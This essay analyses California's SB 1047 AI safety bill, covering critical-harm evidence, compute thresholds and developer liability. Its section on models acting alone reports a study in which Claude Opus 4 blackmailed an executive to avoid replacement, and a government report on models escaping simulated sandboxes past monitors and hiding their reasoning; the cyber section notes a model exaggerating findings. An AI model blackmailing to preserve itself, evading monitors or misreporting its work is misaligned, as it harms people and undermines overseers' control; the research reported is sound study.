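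Wiener answered that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus. Other sponsors likewise told Lovely that they worried about catastrophes far smaller than human extinction. The bill's definition supports this, since the weapons and cyberattack clauses do not require a machine to have goals. Lemley's objection therefore applies mainly to the autonomy clause. The investors' point about existing crimes applies more widely, but criminal law punishes an attacker afterwards. It deters people who fear prison, but it does not require a developer to find out what its model can do.

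Bengio and colleagues had replied that companies should not mind being accountable for risks that were only science fiction. To see why this works only if compliance is cheap, let C be what a developer spends each year to comply, p the chance that it becomes liable for a critical harm, and L the cost of that liability. Its expected yearly cost is then

C + p × L.

If there is no risk, p is zero and the second term disappears. The developer still pays C, and someone who believes p is zero will also believe that paying C has no benefit. The professors' reply addresses only the second term.

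The bill's requirements included security, testing and yearly audits. An earlier draft let a developer exempt a model by certifying that it had no hazardous capabilities. The privacy committee removed that exemption, partly because developers had to certify before training, when there was no model to test. The committee also acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless."

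In his Fortune article, Bengio described the requirements as light. But he conceded that for developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise."

The professors could have made a stronger argument by comparing the cost of compliance with the harm it might prevent. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year for a developer would be worth paying if compliance lowered the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, or of a $50 billion disaster by a hundredth of a point. Precautions can therefore be justified even when a disaster is unlikely, but supporters needed to establish that the risk was not close to zero and that the precautions would reduce it.

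### Evidence on biological weapons

No publicly documented event appears to have met the bill's definition of critical harm by early December 2026. The evidence concerns whether models were becoming capable of contributing to such an event. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that experts thought attacks on the electric grid and help with chemical weapons could become possible as the technology developed.

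The controlled studies available when the legislature voted had found that language models gave little help with biological attacks. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams wrote attack plans with or without a language model, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

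Wiener instead cited expert judgments about the trend in AI capabilities. One expert, who had tested a model intensively, thought such tools had been useless a year earlier but were now "quite good." The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected advanced models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. These judgments are compatible with the null results, which concerned models that already existed. The privacy committee similarly thought it possible, but unlikely, that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm.

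The evidence became more worrying in 2025. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory work in their own specialties. The virologists averaged 22%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the full test. In May, Anthropic reported a small trial in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

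Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and other mass-casualty weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to make this kind of judgment before release.

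*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, which is much harder than writing a good plan for it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, on harmless tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. About 5% of the group with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the group without. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

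This is the most realistic of these studies, and it suggests that the high scores on written tests overstated how much models helped beginners. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and it provides little evidence about how much a model could help someone who already has laboratory skills.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Criminals had already shown that a cyberattack could exceed the $500 million threshold. In February 2024, ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3 billion. Nobody has attributed the attack to an AI model, so it would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill.

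In 2024 there was little sign that AI was making such attacks worse. Microsoft reported in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that state-backed hackers were trying out language models, but that it had not identified any significant attacks that used them. Tests suggested this could change. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues found that an agent based on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them.

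By 2025, attackers were using AI models to carry out much of the work in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described a group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, although the model sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings.

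Neither case would have met the definition. Even if all 17 organizations had paid a $500,000 ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. The espionage campaign involved stolen information, with no reported casualties or damage on the required scale. The model's role matters more than the losses, because a model that conducts most of an intrusion is doing what the cyberattack clause describes.

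AI has also greatly increased the number of known software flaws. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Even if that share holds for all of the new flaws, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of them, roughly twice as many as the year before.

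Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to them were not marked as fixed, so about 4% of the total had been repaired. Defenders therefore have a large and growing backlog, though these counts don't measure damage and so don't show that a critical harm was close.

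### Evidence on models acting alone

The autonomy clause had the least evidence behind it in 2024, when agents lost track of long tasks and rarely worked without supervision. Losses as large as the clause required were possible. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea, and there is no public evidence that an AI agent acted on its own.

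Laboratory tests have since produced conduct of the kind the clause describes. Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Extortion is a crime that requires intent, so a human who did the same would have met that part of the clause. But the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and nobody was harmed. The result shows that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

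More recent evidence concerns whether people can supervise such systems at all. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

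The models in the escape tests were following instructions, so the tests measured what they could do rather than what they would choose to do. Predicting their choices is also getting harder. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it would behave unsupervised. The assessments SB 1047 required would have relied on such tests.

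## Regulating by model size or by use

A harm counted under SB 1047 only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had caused or materially enabled it. The bill covered models based on the size of their training run, which doesn't directly measure what a model can do. LeCun and Ng thought this was the wrong basis for a law. They wanted California to regulate what people build with AI rather than the underlying models.

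### The two thresholds

The final bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips and paid less. Salaries and data did not count. The compute figure matched one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, and the dollar figure was meant to exclude small companies' models.

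The version the Senate passed in May 2024 was broader and had no dollar figure. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes early wording that would have judged performance by commonly used benchmarks.

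This clause would have kept the law aimed at capability as training became more efficient. Critics feared that it would therefore cover smaller and smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. It was also hard to apply. Nobody was known to have released a model trained with 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to guess how well one would perform.

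When the bill reached the Assembly, Wiener removed the clause and added the $100 million requirement. The bill had covered models that met either of two conditions, and now it covered only those that met both. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change severely weakened it.

### Working out which models qualified

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers it chooses in advance. One is the number of parameters, which are mostly weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model trains on. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the standard approximation to compare open models:

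training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while the Assembly was considering the bill. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

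6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

which agrees with the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is 38% of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the most powerful open-weight model of its day.

The dollar cost of a training run depends on the speed of the chips and the price of renting them. Meta used H100s, then Nvidia's main chip for training AI, and each performed between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second in practice. At 400 trillion, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. An H100 rented for about $2.85 an hour at the start of 2024, according to Cheah's *$2 H100s*. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a price index that stood at $3.06 in September 2024. At those prices, the run would have cost roughly $200 million.

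The law firm Foley (2024) and Understanding AI both estimate that such a run would cost about $100 million. At Meta's training speed, the cost would be that low only if an H100 rented for $1.44 an hour. Cheah found such prices in August 2024, but only for small amounts of computing time, and expected large clusters to keep costing $2.90 or more. More efficient training could also have lowered the cost. On the higher estimate, any model that crossed the compute threshold in 2024 would easily have crossed the cost threshold as well.

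DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was much further from the line. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, meaning that it uses only part of itself for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active at a time, and the formula uses the smaller number:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

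This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million by assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. These figures are consistent with the model's size, though some commentators found them hard to believe. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, so the model cost more than that to develop.

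| Training run | Operations | H100-hours at Meta's speed | Cost at $2.85 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $6.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | $75 million |
| A run at the threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $198 million |

### The case for regulating applications

Ng set out the opposing principle most fully in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter he wrote after the Senate vote. He distinguished a technology, which is a tool people can apply in many ways, from an application, which is a particular use of it to meet a customer's needs. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine, an electric car or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, Ng argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. This might prevent some guided bombs from being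 built, but it would also deprive the public of blenders and dialysis machines.

Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, an idea he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By analogy, inspecting a blender's motor doesn't show whether the blender is safe. LeCun held the same view, which fits his wider complaint that regulating research and development would slow the whole field.

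Regulating by use works well for many applications of AI. Suppose a hospital uses a general model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Whether this is safe depends on how often the model errs with that hospital's patients, whether a nurse checks its decisions, and what happens when it is wrong. A regulator of medical devices can examine all of these things, which the model's developer doesn't know. Context matters for misuse too, because a request to find security flaws in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

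Regulating by use works less well when the model itself supplies most of what makes an act dangerous. A motor contributes very little to a guided bomb, since someone else has to provide the explosive and the guidance system. If a chatbot could lead a novice through making a pathogen, it would supply the expertise the novice lacked. There would also be no equivalent of a bomb factory to regulate, because the only product involved would be the general-purpose chatbot and the only other party would be an attacker already breaking the law.

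Agents fit the analogy even less well, because they can carry out a task without anyone building a specialized product around them. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, for example, the attackers directed Claude but left most of the work to it.

Governments already control some materials, such as explosives and enriched uranium, before anyone has turned them into a product, because a person who has them needs comparatively little else to do great harm. They leave motors largely alone. Whether an AI model is more like a motor or an explosive depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can do. The trials available in 2024 suggested that models were more like motors, at least for biological weapons. The evidence on cyberattacks has since shifted toward the comparison with explosives, while the 2026 trial with laboratory novices still found no clear advantage from using a model.

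Ng also pointed out that nobody knew how to stop people adapting a model to harmful ends. Users had tricked even well-protected models into giving harmful answers, and people could remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning. He therefore argued against holding developers responsible, because they could not guarantee safety. But the same facts make it more important to find out what a model can do before releasing it. The final bill partly met his objection by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety.

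California could regulate AI by both model size and use. Wiener had pointed to nine other bills on particular uses of AI, and a state can regulate hospital software while also requiring the developer of the model inside it to test for catastrophic risks. Ng's argument is strong against a law that relies on model size to deal with every kind of harm, but weaker against one that covers a few catastrophes and leaves the rest to other laws.

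### Why supporters used size

Several of the bill's duties began before training, so developers had to know in advance whether the bill applied. Developers could estimate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens, and cost from the price of chips, before there was a model to test. The dollar threshold also gave startups a simple way to check that they were exempt without paying for an evaluation.

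Compute was also a reasonable guide to capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises. Regulators can detect and measure compute, partly because only a few companies make the chips.

Meta relied on this regularity when it planned Llama 3. Its researchers trained small models with at most 10^22 operations and used the results, along with those of older models, to forecast how the largest model would score on a test of scientific reasoning. The largest model's training run was almost 4,000 times as large, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast was only slightly too low. This is good evidence that compute predicted general ability within one family of models. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between developers who use different methods, and no direct evidence about weapons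 or cyberattacks.

Supporters could defend a compute threshold even if compute was only a rough measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes one function of such a threshold as an "initial filter." Under SB 1047, crossing the threshold did not stop a company from releasing a model, but it required the company to test the model to find out whether there was anything to worry about.

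### Objections from both directions

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations could miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones. The leading models of the time had used about a tenth of that amount, and the committee thought it conceivable that a model of that size would one day be able to cause a critical harm. It also imagined a future in which developers were training models with 10^29 operations and rigorous testing at 10^26 made no sense. Newsom later justified his veto by objecting that the threshold could miss dangerous smaller models.

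*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a more general criticism by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thought fixed thresholds were likely to fail.

A state agency would have updated SB 1047's compute threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. If the bill caught too many harmless models, the agency could have raised the compute threshold. Missing dangerous models would have been much harder to correct, because lowering the compute threshold would have added only models that cost more than $100 million. Even lowering it to 10^24 operations would not have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the bill.

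Falling prices would have widened this gap. The index that Crosley cites had dropped to $2.36 an hour by June 2025, at which a 10^26 run would cost about $164 million. If prices had kept falling at that rate, the run would have cost under $100 million by around the end of 2026, even without faster chips. Understanding AI had warned in July 2024 that the dollar figure might leave the bill "toothless" in this way.

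### How well compute has predicted danger

DeepSeek-V3 was an early sign that training compute could be an unreliable proxy for capability. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimated that training those two models took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. It inferred these numbers from benchmark scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of about two. Even if both estimates were twice the true figures, DeepSeek-V3 would still have used about a fifth as much compute as either model.

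Part of DeepSeek's success came from distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. The company used a separate reasoning model, from its R1 series, to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. SB 1047's definition did not specify whether to count the compute used to train the model that produced the outputs. A developer could have trained a large model, used its outputs to train a much smaller one and argued that only the smaller run counted.

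Reasoning models weakened the proxy further. These models learn to reason mainly during the later stages of training, which used to take about a hundredth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. In its example, the cost of initial training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million. That would take the model from above SB 1047's cost threshold to far below it. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

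Users can also buy more capability after training by letting a model run for longer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of ten. If someone lets it make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing laws and codes that use compute thresholds and found that none imposes any duty based on compute used at run time. This kind of use is growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

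The most direct way to test SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations is to check whether the models that produced worrying evidence exceeded it. OpenAI's o3, which outscored expert virologists on questions about their own specialties, probably did not. Epoch AI judged that o3 was trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, which by its own estimate is less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. Claude Opus 4, which improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon in Anthropic's trial, was borderline, since Epoch AI guessed that its training used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

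On these estimates, SB 1047 would probably not have required OpenAI to test o3 for its ability to help with a biological attack. The model's score is the kind of result that the bill's tests were meant to uncover, though this doesn't mean o3 was dangerous.

There is less evidence that the threshold caught harmless models, partly because few models crossed it at first. The first was Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That article projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projections cover only notable, publicly known models. If they are roughly right, the 10^26 threshold will soon no longer single out frontier models, and a regulator would have to raise it or supervise hundreds of models.

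The largest training runs have grown more slowly than many people expected. An Epoch AI researcher estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. Companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. But developers often don't publish their compute, so outsiders can't tell how many of the strongest models at the end of 2026 exceed the bill's threshold. Spending suggests the leading companies could easily cross it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, nearly a hundred times the bill's dollar figure, though only part of that went on training.

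Even when a covered model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, smaller models may soon gain it too. Epoch AI concluded in a review of its findings from 2025 that frontier abilities were likely to become widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Such models are far below the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train, according to *UberWeb*. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, whatever its size, was six to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators and defenders early warning of a new ability, but it will not confine that ability to covered models for long.

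### The problem of hidden training runs

A compute threshold also depends on someone detecting large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold for restraining dangerous AI works only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models and if models below the threshold stay safe. The first condition would fail if developers could spread a run across several small clusters.

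SB 1047 required customer checks only for clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s in the number format Meta used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size running at the same speed could complete 10^26 operations in about six months. Someone could therefore have trained a covered model on rented chips without the operator having to ask who they were. The developer would still have had to follow the rest of the bill, but the state would have had to rely on the developer's honesty.

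### Other ways to draw the line

Each alternative to training compute gives up something that made it attractive. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining training and run-time compute in a rough measure of capability:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute),

where a and b are weights that someone would have to estimate. If they were equal, running a model with ten times as much compute would make up for training it with a tenth as much. This captures what reasoning models can do better than training compute alone. But a developer can't know before training how much compute its customers will use, and with open weights it may never find out.

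Testing capabilities directly would come closest to measuring danger, but every developer, including small ones, would have to test its models to learn whether the law applied. Wiener removed that burden when he dropped the "similar or greater performance" clause. A third option is to use a characteristic of the company, such as revenue, which doesn't fall when a large developer finds a cheaper way to train a model. SB 53 later used revenue alongside the 10^26 threshold. A revenue test protects small firms more reliably than a limit on training costs, but it leaves out a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

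## What developers would have been liable for

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that trained models above its thresholds, and the state could have sued a company that broke them. Training such a model would not in itself have made a company liable. The final text was much narrower than opponents often claimed when they said it would make developers pay for whatever anyone did with their models, though some of its wording gave opponents reason to worry.

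### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who carelessly injures another person usually has to pay for the injury. This is called negligence, and California's Civil Code has long made people responsible for harm they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill." The test is whether they took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has been negligent, but a driver who does so during a first, unforeseeable seizure probably hasn't.

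Under strict liability, whoever causes harm has to pay for it, even if they were careful. A demolition company, for example, is liable if its explosives crack a neighbor's wall. Courts apply this rule to a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out.

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. In its modern form, a defendant was negligent if

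B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution the defendant didn't take, P is how much the precaution would have lowered the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a filter that lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The filter prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would install it. If the disaster happens anyway, a developer that installed the filter and took every other worthwhile precaution owes nothing under negligence. Under strict liability it owes $500 million.

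SB 1047 used the negligence standard. Bengio and his co-signers wrote in their August letter that the bill "doesn't even hold companies strictly liable" if a catastrophe occurs.

### The duty of care in the final text

SB 1047's main duties were in section 22603, which would have required developers to take reasonable care when testing for critical harm and choosing safeguards. When testing, they would have had to consider what might happen if someone modified the model after training. They would also have needed to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

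A separate rule prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This rule did not mention care, so if a developer tested a model as well as anyone could and released it, and it turned out to have a dangerous ability that no known test would have revealed, the state could have argued that the risk was unreasonable all along and that the release broke the law. A court would more likely have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, as in negligence law, but the bill did not specify this.

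Section 22606(b) gave courts four things to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm

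The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive," so a developer with the best protocol in the industry could still be found liable if the whole industry was careless.

### Penalties and damages

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. Injured people could still sue under tort law, which includes negligence, because the bill did not change their existing rights.

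For a first violation, the maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For any later violation, it was 30%. The bill's cost threshold for a model trained from scratch was $100 million, so the lowest maximums for such a model were about $10 million and $30 million. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 later capped penalties at $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis.

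The state could have collected this penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. For example, if a developer failed to secure its model's weights and thieves used a stolen copy to take $1 million from bank accounts, the violation would have met this condition, even though the bill's threshold for critical harm was $500 million.

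Damages could have been far larger than the penalty. If an attack on hospitals caused $600 million in harm, the Attorney General could have sought $600 million in damages as well as a $10 million penalty. But the state would have had to prove that the developer broke the rules and that this led to the harm. The state could also have sought punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, under an existing law that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

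Developers could not have avoided this liability through contracts that shifted it to their customers. If a company had unreasonably arranged its subsidiaries to limit its liability, and this would have stopped the state from recovering money, a court could have made the related companies pay too.

### How the standard changed

| Version | Main test for the developer | Penalty of perjury | Fines without harm |
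|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Rule out dangerous abilities, or adopt a list of safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| June and July 2024 | Provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |
| August 2024 onward | Take reasonable care | No | Only for an imminent risk or threat |

Under the bill's original test, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for changes that people might make after training, and to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

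A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, saying a developer had to train a model to test it but couldn't train it until it had established that the model was safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in April that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that the model was safe. If it couldn't, which the committee expected to be the usual case, it could still train the model with safeguards in place. Under the early text, a developer would also be excused for a good-faith mistake if it reported the mistake promptly and stopped operating the model.

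By May the determination had become a "limited duty exemption." A coalition complained in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, that only the terminology had changed. In June Wiener agreed to remove the exemption, according to a CalMatters transcript of the Assembly hearing. He also agreed to drop a requirement to follow "covered guidance," a broad category that included industry best practices and standards from outside bodies.

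The bill now required every covered developer to have a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. In an August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty." Two weeks later Wiener replaced it with reasonable care. Brookings thought the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable, since courts had hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care. Reasonable care concerns how a developer behaved rather than how confident it can be in the result, a difference that matters because nobody can predict the results of this technology well.

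The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that executives would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less informative. This was a better argument against the penalty than Y Combinator's warning about jail. Removing the penalty reduced the incentive to list everything but didn't eliminate it, because an executive would still have had to sign a yearly assessment of the harms a model might cause.

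Finally, the amendments ended most fines for violations that had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic had asked for this, and Brookings called it the most significant amendment. Brookings slightly overstated the change by saying that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text limited fines in roughly this way, but not injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Calvin explained that existing law already reserved injunctions for conduct that threatens irreparable injury. A developer that skipped its safety tests but caused no harm would therefore probably have paid no fine, but a court could have stopped it if the state showed a serious enough danger.

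Wiener had described the bill as though this limit already existed. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), dated July 1, he said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs." But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June text let the state seek fines without showing any harm. Even under the final text, a harm smaller than a catastrophe was enough.

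### Criticisms of text that had already gone

Some opponents kept attacking provisions after legislators had removed them. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability." The amended bill required reasonable care, which is not a guarantee and makes liability depend on fault. The best support for the Chamber's claim is the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, because the wording of that ban doesn't mention care.

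A week earlier, SIIA (2024) had told Newsom that the bill assumed developers could "assure the safety of their models," but by then the bill no longer required assurance. In an August letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, Lofgren complained that firms would have to follow guidance that did not yet exist. But Wiener had agreed in June to drop the covered-guidance requirement, and under the final text developers only had to consider such guidance.

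The perjury and reasonable assurance provisions were still in the bill when Andreessen Horowitz objected to them. Li's August 6 article also predated the last amendments, but her main objection did not depend on them.

### Responsibility for other people's misuse

LeCun had opposed regulating AI as a technology before SB 1047. In The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021), he said he generally preferred to regulate "a particular application." In June 2024 he extended this view to liability, writing on X that developers would stop developing a technology if they were liable for bad uses of products built from it. Ng made a version of the same argument when he drew a comparison with makers of electric motors.

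Li also wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable alongside the person who misused a model, and that no developer could "predict every possible use of their model." She was partly right, since a developer could have had to pay after someone else's crime, but only if it had broken the bill's rules.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, answered Li in an open letter. He pointed out that the bill required developers only to adopt reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, not to predict every use. A developer would have had to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, but would not have had to foresee that a swindler would use it to write fake invoices.

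Li's objection is stronger for the parts of the definition that are hard to test. Developers can check whether a model can guide someone through growing a virus, but they can't list every way an agent could break the law or every harm covered by the catch-all clause for "other grave harms." The bill would have required them to look for such harms as carefully as a reasonable developer would, not to foresee them all, but they could not have known in advance how thorough a court would expect them to be.

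LeCun's prediction that liability would stop development is too strong as a general claim. American manufacturers can be strictly liable for defects in their cars and power tools, and they still make both. The prediction is more plausible if developers can't tell what they must do to avoid liability, or if they would have to pay for crimes they could do little to prevent.

### Did ordinary law already go further?

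Wiener replied that existing tort law was broader than the bill. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model had cost to train, while SB 1047 allowed only the Attorney General to sue and covered only the largest models. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow." Ramakrishnan similarly argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern advanced AI until there is stronger regulation of how companies develop and release it.

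Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, writing that contracts govern most software and that courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses when the two sides have a contract. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote on his blog, Hyperdimensional, that software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service and that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence cases against them because careful software development is hard to define.

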